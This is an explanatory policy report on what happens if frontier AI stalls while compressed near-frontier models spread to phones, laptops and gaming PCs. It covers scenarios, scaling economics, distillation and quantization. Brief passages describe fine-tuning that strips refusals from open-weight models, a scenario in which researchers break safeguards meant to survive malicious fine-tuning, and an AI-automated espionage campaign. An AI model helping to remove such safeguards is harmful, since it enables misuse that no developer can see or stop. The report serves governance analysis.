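# If frontier AI stalls while near-frontier models spread to personal devices: risks, monitoring and governance

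## What is the scenario, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in large data centres, and a small number of companies build and operate them. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. It has risen fast for more than a decade, and cheaper models have followed at a distance. In this scenario, the frontier stalls, meaning that it rises very little or not at all for a period of years. Meanwhile, engineers keep getting more capability out of less hardware, until an ordinary person can run a near-frontier model at home on a phone, a laptop, or a PC with one gaming graphics card. A near-frontier model can do most of the same tasks as a frontier model, though less reliably.

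A stall matters because it lets cheaper models and devices close their lag, the time they take to reach a capability after the frontier does. Suppose, for illustration, that laptops lag by two years. While the frontier advances, they stay two years behind. If the frontier stalls but efficiency keeps improving, laptops catch up after two years, and the large companies have nothing better left to sell or withhold. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) makes the milder point that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow than when it is rapid.

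### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The numbers inside the function are called parameters, or weights. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, describes them as encoding everything the model has learned from data. For practical purposes the file of weights is the model, so anyone who has the file and a machine with enough memory to hold it can run the model. At one byte per weight, a billion parameters take up one gigabyte (GB). The largest downloadable models have around a trillion parameters and so need about 1,000 GB, far more than any home computer can hold in memory.

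Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds the model data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is using the finished model to produce output, and it doesn't change the weights.

Engineers measure the work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two FLOP per parameter for every token it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of a thousand tokens. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals the work of 500 billion such answers. The best gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the arithmetic for one answer would occupy it for a couple of seconds and the arithmetic for the training run for more than 30,000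 years. (Real speeds are lower, because the card spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and a model of that size would not fit on the card without compression.)

Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that its cost rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. But the developer pays for training only once, and anyone who later obtains the weights gets the trained model for the cost of downloading it.

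Since 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 models, developers have trained models to reason step by step before they answer, which multiplies the number of tokens per answer and makes the slow hardware in personal devices more of a handicap. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset, costs a tiny fraction of what the original training run did, so a person who has the weights can also change how the model behaves.

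### Who can see or stop a misuse?

A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or another program, and every request runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore log requests, screen them automatically, refuse them, suspend accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. Clever prompting still gets past these controls, but the developer has a chance of noticing. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed a Chinese espionage campaign in which, according to the Government Office for Science, AI had automated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic could find the attackers because they were using its own service.

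The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have led this practice. When someone runs such a model on a personal device, the prompts never leave the device, so the developer does not know about any misuse and could not stop it if it did. Before publication, the developer can choose the training data, teach the model to refuse certain requests, or decide not to publish, but it has no influence afterwards. Fine-tuning easily removes the refusals, as the Government Office for Science acknowledges.

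Running an open-weight model on a rented server is an intermediate case. It is common because individuals who want to use the largest open models mostly have to rent the hardware. The cloud company may not read what its customers type, but it knows who pays and can cut them off. Once the model is small enough to run on a device at home, the user no longer needs the cloud company, and no intermediary is left.

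Open weights also have benefits. Outsiders can test an open model and study its inner workings in ways they can't with a closed one, and hospitals or public offices can use one without sending sensitive records to a foreign company. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treats open models as a check on the concentration of power, provided societies build strong defences against their misuse.

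### Three classes of personal device

Memory limits which models a device can run at a useful speed, because the weights have to stay in fast memory while the model runs. On a phone or laptop, the model shares that memory with the operating system and other open apps, while a gaming graphics card has its own memory.

| Class | Memory | Rough price in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 to 16 GB in better models | Several hundred dollars to somewhat over $1,000 |
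| Laptop | 8 GB at the cheap end, commonly 16 to 32 GB, up to 128 GB in a few models | From several hundred dollars; $1,999 for the cheapest MacBook Pro; several thousand for the largest memory |
| PC with one gaming card | 8 to 32 GB on the card | Card alone: from $420 for 8 GB to $4,800 or more for 32 GB |

These prices are high by recent standards, and in 2026 a worldwide shortage of memory chips was raising them in every class. Apple added $400 to the price of its cheapest MacBook Pro in June (Tyson, 2026, *RAM crisis bites Apple as unprecedented Mac and iPad price rises arrive*), and by November it expected memory costs to keep climbing (Mehrotra, 2026, *Apple issues a grim warning as memory costs soar*). Manufacturers kept selling laptops with only 8 GB of memory, which James (2026), in *RAM prices are crazy high*, blamed on the same shortage.

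Gaming cards fared worst, with prices rising 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which uses the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. The entry-level RTX 5050, from the chipmaker Nvidia, reached $420 in the United States, 68% above its list price. The RTX 5090, the 32 GB card that people who run models at home most want, cost over €5,200 in Germany in September against a list price of €2,099, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). Windows Central's *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800* reports that the card alone cost more than some complete PCs containing one. Supply was so short that TechSpot treated the RTX 5080, which has half the memory of the RTX 5090, as Nvidia's top gaming card in practice.

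So one part of the scenario, cheaper hardware, was missing at the end of 2026. If memory stays expensive, the spread of capability has to come from software: better model designs, distillation (training a small model on a stronger one's outputs) and quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits). But memory prices could also fall. Data centres buy from the same memory makers as phone and laptop companies, so a stall that cut data-centre orders would probably free supply for other buyers.

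### How foresight studies treat a stall

Government bodies and think tanks have written several scenarios of this kind, mainly so that officials can test policies against them. The scenarios differ in how capable AI is when progress stalls and in what happens to existing models afterward.

In "Progress Stalls", the most cautious of the four scenarios in the OECD paper, frontier progress levels off soon after 2025, so the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues give several possible causes, including limits to scaling and a collapse in investment. They compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. To quantify the plateau, they assumed that the length of task AI systems could complete more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, would double once and then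 stop growing. AI systems in 2030 could then manage four-hour software tasks but only about three minutes of general computer use. In two variants, progress is uneven: in one, AI improves further at narrow work such as coding and mathematics, and in the other, simple agents become dependable.

The paper uses evidence only up to October 2025, and the plateau it describes is already too low. According to figures the Government Office for Science takes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, frontier models could handle software tasks of about 12 hours by February 2026, three times the level at which progress stops in the OECD scenario. A stall that began now would leave much more capable systems than the error-prone assistants the OECD describes. Hobbs and colleagues assume that people keep adopting existing capabilities and building applications on them, but they do not consider where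 the models run. Their comparison with aircraft could have raised that question, since flying became cheap and common in the decades after airliners stopped getting faster.

"Plateau", by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), is the scenario that explicitly combines a stall in frontier AI with the spread of capable models to personal devices. It appears in *Advanced AI*, the paper edition of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. It assumes that high-quality training data run out, agents fail at long tasks, firms adopt AI slowly, and investors lose patience. In the scenario, progress flattens by late 2026, but distillation continues, and developers compress the best models until capable ones run on phones and laptops without an internet connection. Some firms publish older or smaller models, and communities adapt them to their own languages and needs.

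The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether an imaginary company's last giant training run succeeds. The run uses five times the compute of any earlier public model. In "A bright winter" it disappoints, AI shares crash, and society gets a useful, affordable technology with time to adjust. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations defend themselves, and no one uses AI to make a novel bioweapon. In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds. Four months later, a rival publishes an open-weight model of similar strength, with safeguards meant to survive malicious fine-tuning. A research collective breaks the safeguards by December 2027, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments.

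The two endings differ in whether the stall lasts. The disaster happens only after progress resumes. If the stall lasts, models remain too weak to do great damage, so having them on every laptop is mostly a benefit. Neither ending covers the hardest case, a lasting stall at a level where models are already dangerous. Real events have moved towards that case, since the agents of 2026 are much better at long tasks than Özcan and colleagues assumed.

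The UK government's scenarios come closer to this scenario. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of compute constraints, the limits of current designs and a lack of specialised data. The slowdown starts from a high level, as even the lowest score on the study's capability scale stands for systems substantially better than those of 2026. The gap between open and closed models narrows, but most businesses still reach AI through the cloud, and defenders generally keep pace with attackers. A companion scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same capability score, but conflict disrupts chip supply, cheaper open-weight models nearly match closed ones, and attackers outpace defenders, with AI running hacking campaigns that last for weeks. On a five-point scale where higher is safer, the Government Office for Science gives security a 4 in "Slow Burn" and a 2 in "Open Frontier".

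The comparison suggests that wider access might cause the harm, because capability is the same in both scenarios while access differs. But it isn't evidence of this, because the same team chose both scores, and "Open Frontier" also has worse relations between states, which would raise cyberattacks by itself. Neither scenario deals specifically with personal devices. The study is about who can obtain the weights, whatever machine they then use.

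The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* assigns a 5% probability to a plateau in which change comes mainly from the adoption of existing capabilities, and 50% to progress at the present pace. The OECD team and the Government Office for Science do not give probabilities.

No stall had begun by December 2026. The frontier was still rising quickly. According to METR, the length of software task that the best model could finish about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A stall is therefore a hypothesis, and probably not the most likely outcome. It still deserves analysis, partly because even a 5% chance is large when controls built around a few data centres might stop working. Capability is also spreading to cheap hardware with or without a stall, so many of the consequences would still follow, more slowly, if the frontier kept moving. The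 later a stall comes, the more capable the models that eventually reach home computers would be. After a stop in early 2024, those models would have managed software tasks of a few minutes, compared with a full day's work after a stop in 2026.

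## Can the frontier stall while efficiency keeps improving?

The scenario seems to require that engineers keep getting more capability out of each unit of compute while the companies with the most compute gain almost nothing from those improvements. These conditions are in tension, because the largest companies normally gain a great deal from better methods. If a better training method lets a small firm match last year's best model for a tenth of the money, a large firm can apply the same method to its own budget and move further ahead.

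### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from a curve that relates spending on training compute to model performance. Cheaper chips and better algorithms push this curve upward over time. Together they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

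Performance is p = f(i), where i is the investment in dollars and f improves every year. As f improves, the investment needed for a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, including for the largest investors, which they call the performance effect. In their example, a large investor reaches a capability first, a medium-sized company reaches it later and an individual last, by which time the large investor has something better.

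In this model, the frontier is the value of f at the largest budget anyone spends. It rises if that budget grows or if f improves at that budget, so a stall needs a reason why neither happens. Pilz and colleagues describe one possible reason, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra efficiency has barely improved the leaders' results since then. It still makes the task cheaper for everyone else, so they catch up.

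If frontier capabilities stalled, leading developers would keep some advantages. They could run far more copies of the same model and tie it to products that customers already use.

Some techniques also work mostly through the access effect, whether or not there is a ceiling. Distillation is one of them, according to an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, because it brings a small model closer to its teacher but does little to raise the frontier.

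### Frozen capability and frozen spending

A "stall" can mean two things. In the first, frozen capability, neither more compute nor better algorithms produce a noticeably more capable model, and efficiency gains only make existing capability cheaper. In the second, frozen spending, the largest developers stop increasing their training budgets, but those budgets keep buying more as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper.

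By a rough estimate, frontier capability would keep improving at about half its former pace if spending on training compute froze. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so effective compute has grown about twelvefold. If spending froze, physical compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, which is about 1.4-fold a year if price performance doubles every two years. Effective compute would then grow about 4.2-fold a year. Capability tends to follow the logarithm of effective compute, so it would improve at a little under 60% of its former pace. If chip prices did not fall, which is closer to the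 conditions of 2026, the figure would be about 44%.

So frozen spending alone slows the frontier but does not stall it in the strict sense. These percentages are probably too high, because growing research budgets have helped pay for the threefold yearly gain in algorithms. How much that gain would shrink depends on how much compute algorithmic research needs.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

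In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide algorithmic advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale and can even harm small models, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. They measure both by compute-equivalent gain, the compute a model needs without the advance divided by the compute it needs with it to reach the same performance. A gain of 2 means the advance halves the compute needed.

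They estimated gains from published papers, then trained two small language models (about 50 million and 110 million parameters), adding techniques to a common baseline.

| Technique | Type | Estimate from published work | Gain in 50M model | Gain in 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models | Dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses a small part of the weights per token) | Dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
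| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored intermediate results) | Dependent | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal values in a stable range) | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |

The largest algorithmic gains are all compute-dependent. Henry Josephson, a co-author of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), estimated that they account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative historical gain. The paper concludes that progress could continue with frozen compute, but in smaller steps.

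The tests also offer a hint that small models benefit more. When Sanderson and colleagues combined rotary embeddings and layer normalisation with FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention, the gain was 3.5× in the smaller model and 1.8× in the larger. This is thin evidence, because both models are tiny by current standards and training stopped well before they had finished learning.

Barnett's results make a compute freeze look less restrictive. He listed 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight model families, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. A quarter needed almost no computation, in several cases because they were faster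 ways of doing mathematically identical work.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. One of today's best gaming cards, running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, could do that work in under five days. Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers can discover a compute-dependent advance in small experiments, even though its full benefit appears later. What counts as "large scale" also changes over time. A company limited to today's compute would still have far more than it needs to benefit from every advance in the table. It would miss only those that appear at scales no one has yet reached, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

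Barnett's estimate of one half is probably too high. He could count only the experiments reported in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale, and he had no data on closed models. Among innovations that needed non-negligible compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends hold until 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap below that would restrict innovation more than it would have in the past.

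Both studies deal with training, but a person with a laptop cares about the resources needed to run a model. In its original tests, for example, multi-query attention left training time almost unchanged but cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Classifying techniques by their training gains therefore understates how much some of them help on personal devices.

### Diminishing returns to scale

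Diminishing returns are the most direct way frontier capability could stall. Each increase in compute usually improves a model less than the one before. If the improvement shrank to almost nothing, algorithms that only substitute for compute would add almost nothing either, because performance would depend on the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency gains would then barely improve the best models (the performance effect), but they would still let more people reach existing levels of capability (the access effect).

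Efficiency research would probably intensify if the frontier stalled. Companies that could no longer sell a better model would compete on price and speed, and small models would gain most because the large ones would have no room left to improve.

The evidence for a general ceiling is weak, however. The clear cases of a ceiling are in narrow tasks such as reading digits or recognising faces. Pilz and colleagues cite work that found a hard limit only in a toy experiment. They also cite a forecast that developers could exhaust high-quality text by 2026, a year in which progress did not slow. Developers have also found new ways to make models more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A general ceiling would have to affect ordinary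 training, the later training that teaches models to reason, and longer reasoning during use.

Individual tasks may reach a ceiling much sooner. Once a model summarises emails well enough, a more capable one adds nothing for that task. A person who uses AI only for such tasks would see something close to this scenario even while the frontier kept advancing.

### Loss of investment

Investors could stop paying before the technology stops improving. Epoch AI's essay argues that efficiency normally raises spending, because cheaper AI can replace more of the other things firms pay for, above all labour. Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while better algorithms made each result cheaper.

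The essay also gives a precedent for the opposite. As computing became vastly cheaper, spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US economic output in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Demand had probably saturated, since a person who owns one good phone gets little from a second. If AI reached a similar point, a method that halved the cost of running a model would mostly reduce total spending.

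Efficiency research would survive a loss of investment, but with fewer people and fewer experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's simple model, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Halving both inputs halves the pace, and halving compute alone slows it by about 27%. The exponents are rough, but they suggest that even a severe cut would leave a good deal of progress.

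A funding shortage would have mixed effects on small models. A company short of money has a strong reason to make inference cheaper, and distilling an existing strong model costs little compared with training a new one. But many of the best small models are released for free by companies that spent heavily to make them, and a company under financial pressure may stop publishing weights. Weights already published would remain available, as would the techniques for compressing them.

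### Construction and power

A developer can also have the money and still be unable to buy compute fast enough. Epoch AI estimated in a separate analysis how long a company must wait for different amounts of compute:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
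| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year of delay. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its pace up to mid-2025, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With the delays, it would arrive around 2035. Investors who wait to see returns from one stage before funding the next would slow the process further.

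This slows the growth of compute without ending it. Training runs could also keep growing for a year or two after total compute slowed, if companies gave them a larger share of it. The waits can also be shortened. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years.

A physical bottleneck leaves demand and funding intact, so companies have a strong incentive to get more from the chips they have. Much of the resulting efficiency research would help large and small models alike, and the large developers would apply it to their own training runs. This performance effect would keep raising the frontier. Personal devices wouldn't necessarily get better hardware, since they compete with data centres for the same scarce supply.

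### Legal or negotiated limits

The frontier could stall if governments capped training compute or the leading companies agreed to stop advancing it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

A cap on the size of training runs limits physical compute but not algorithmic efficiency, the other factor in effective compute. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a capped developer would have 27 times as much effective compute after three years. Freezing capability would therefore require limits on research as well, which is why Tadepalli favours restrictions on research compute. But these restrictions are weaker now that AI can supply some of the research labour. In the same simple model, a tenfold cut in research compute slows progress to about 35% of its previous pace, but a tenfold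 increase in research labour would more than make up for it.

Strict caps would probably shift research towards small models more than the other three causes would. Barnett thinks it plausible that such caps would push researchers towards innovations that take little compute to develop and that suit systems needing less compute to train. Regulators would also struggle to detect an experiment run on eight chips.

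US export controls on advanced chips have partly tested this. Under them, DeepSeek trained its V3 model to similar or better performance than Meta's Llama 3.1, using 2.8 million chip-hours compared with Llama's 30.8 million on better chips. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, and its chief executive has described the chip restrictions as the company's real problem. The case shows that limits on hardware can push a developer to look harder for efficiency while still holding it back.

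Limits that bound only some developers would have a different effect. If the leading American companies paused and others didn't, the others could catch up through their own training runs, and the pause would end the leaders' advantage before it affected personal devices.

### Was a stall under way in late 2026?

The strongest evidence against a stall is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating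 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But even the lowest figure means faster progress than before.

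The causes of the acceleration, which are disputed, matter more for this scenario than its exact size, because the more of it comes from compute, the more a funding shock would slow progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress requires something like a tenfold increase in research labour, since experiments also need compute and each new idea is harder to find than the last. If she is right, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Tadepalli replies that Anthropic must also have expanded its research compute, which would bring AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

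AI agents also remained poor at inventing methods on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). By the end of November, however, the company was crediting recent gains in its Gemini models to AI systems helping to build their successors, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive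 AI self-improvement*. Frontier capabilities were rising in both accounts.

Only the financial evidence pointed towards a possible stall. On November 5 the Nasdaq, a US share index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Later in November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), which covered the warning, also reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue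 over $300 billion of bonds that year.

Falling share prices do not cut training budgets directly, and a company that pays for data centres out of its own profits can ignore them for a while. A company that borrows can't ignore them if lenders withdraw, so the Bank's warning is the more relevant sign. Even a severe crash would at first freeze spending rather than stop research, because researchers could keep running experiments on the chips already in data centres.

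## How does a capability move from a data centre to a personal device?

Even if a crash froze spending on AI, engineers could keep fitting existing capabilities into less hardware. Their two main methods are distillation and quantization, which they often combine. They can also choose a mixture-of-experts design or train a small model to work through problems in more steps.

### Memory and bandwidth

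The size of the weights follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB, more than any gaming card holds. At 4 bits it needs 13.5 GB, which fits on a 16 GB card. The model also needs memory for the intermediate results it keeps for every token in the conversation, so a model that fits for a short chat may not fit for a long coding session.

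Memory size decides which models fit, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second, mostly decides how fast they run. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every weight for every token, so the processor has to read the whole file each time:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

Apple's M5 Max, a laptop chip released in March 2026, comes with up to 128 GB of memory and reads it at 614 GB per second, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB, so the chip can generate at most 614 ÷ 13.5, or about 45, tokens a second. Halving the model's file size would double this limit, but a faster processor would not raise it.

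Real speeds are lower. According to the post, speed on Apple's recent laptops falls by 30–50% once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens. Some models partly get around the limit with a small extra module that predicts several tokens ahead for the main model to check in a single pass.

### Distillation

The classic method comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A model that chooses between possible answers first gives each answer i a score zᵢ, then turns the scores into probabilities:

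qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher model completing "The capital of Australia is" gives Canberra a score of 5, Sydney 2 and Paris 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%. At T = 4 they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The higher temperature makes it much easier to see that the teacher scores Sydney above Paris. That ranking contains information about how the teacher generalises that is missing from the answer "Canberra" alone.

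The student's training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(correct answer, student at T = 1) + λ × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T)

The cross-entropy, H, is large when the student gives a low probability to something that has a high probability in the target. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts compared with the correct answers. Hinton and colleagues got their best results when the correct answers counted for considerably less than the teacher. The factor T² compensates for raising the temperature, which shrinks the teacher's influence on training by roughly that factor. Later papers such as *Student-friendly Knowledge Distillation* (2023) write the teacher's term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which trains the student in the same way because the two measures differ only by an amount the student cannot change.

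Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single number in the small network, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had indicated how much each one resembled a 3.

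A language model makes the same kind of choice at every token, so the method carries over directly if the developer has the teacher's weights. Outsiders usually cannot see a closed model's full probabilities, so they collect its written answers, including any reasoning it shows, and train the student to predict that text. In the formula, this means setting λ to zero and treating the teacher's text as the correct answer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people call this distillation, somewhat inaccurately. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, whereas developers train large models from scratch on trillions.

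The results of that distillation show which abilities transfer well. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train four smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
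| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, so even the largest student needs only about a twentieth of the memory. The smallest student would fit on almost any phone, and it kept most of the teacher's score on MATH. On GPQA, it lost nearly all of the teacher's advantage over random guessing, which would score 25% on the four-option questions. A plausible explanation is that a small model can learn a procedure, such as solving an equation, with relatively few weights, while each separate fact takes up more of them. Epoch AI similarly finds that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recalled knowledge.

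Distilled models can also look better on popular benchmarks than they are in general use, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Imitation doesn't supply all of a model's reasoning ability either, so developers still need reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Interconnects' newsletter post *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that copying from closed models explains at most a small part of the strength of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026.

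### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. In the simplest version that Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes, the software takes a block of 32 weights, chooses a scale factor s for the block and stores each weight w as a small whole number:

q = round(w ÷ s), and when the model runs, w ≈ s × q

Suppose the weight furthest from zero in a block is −0.8 and another weight is 0.234. Four bits can represent the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7, so the scale s is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. The software divides 0.234 by s and rounds the result to 2, which it later converts back to 0.2. With 8 bits, the restored value is 0.231. With 2 bits, which allow only four values, it is 0.4. Each bit removed doubles the spacing between values and roughly quadruples the average squared error.

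Model files are larger than their labels suggest because each block also stores its scale factor. In *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the "8-bit" file used 8.5 bits per weight and the "4-bit" file 4.88, partly because the 4-bit format keeps some sensitive weights at 6 bits. The dense 27-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 15 GB in practice, which lowers its speed limit on the M5 Max from 45 to about 41 tokens a second.

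Kurt compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, into 13 formats and tested each on five benchmarks. The original averaged 69.5%. An 8-bit version averaged 69.4%, and a common 4-bit version, with a file 69% smaller than the original's, averaged 69.2%. The smallest 3-bit version averaged 65.5%. It scored 68.3% on multi-step school maths problems, compared with the original's 77.6%, but did about as well as the original on a multiple-choice test of common sense. A slightly larger 3-bit format averaged 68.8%, so how a format allocates its bits matters as well as how many it uses.

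Short tests can miss larger losses in agents, which take many steps and build on their own earlier output. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that an existing 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 96.9% on the AIME maths test, against 97.7% for the original. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls, it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. No earlier version at 3 bits or below solved more than 72% as many.

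Kim traced the problem partly to the usual practice of tuning low-bit files to reproduce the original model's predictions on short pieces of web text. Kim instead used recordings of the original model working as an agent, and counted errors only on the tokens the model wrote, not on the long files and tool outputs it had read. A final round of tuning added general questions, because an early 2-bit file tuned only on coding had fallen to 77.3% on AIME.

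| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 55.6 GB, including image input | 44 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 bits | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 bits | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

The 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit versions scored within the test's noise of the original, so the extra tasks they solved are probably luck. Kim gave each model one attempt per task and tested only one model family. The comparison with earlier versions is also rough, because another company tested those with a different agent program. But if the method works on other models, a file that needed a 16 GB card at 4 bits would fit on a 12 GB card with memory left over.

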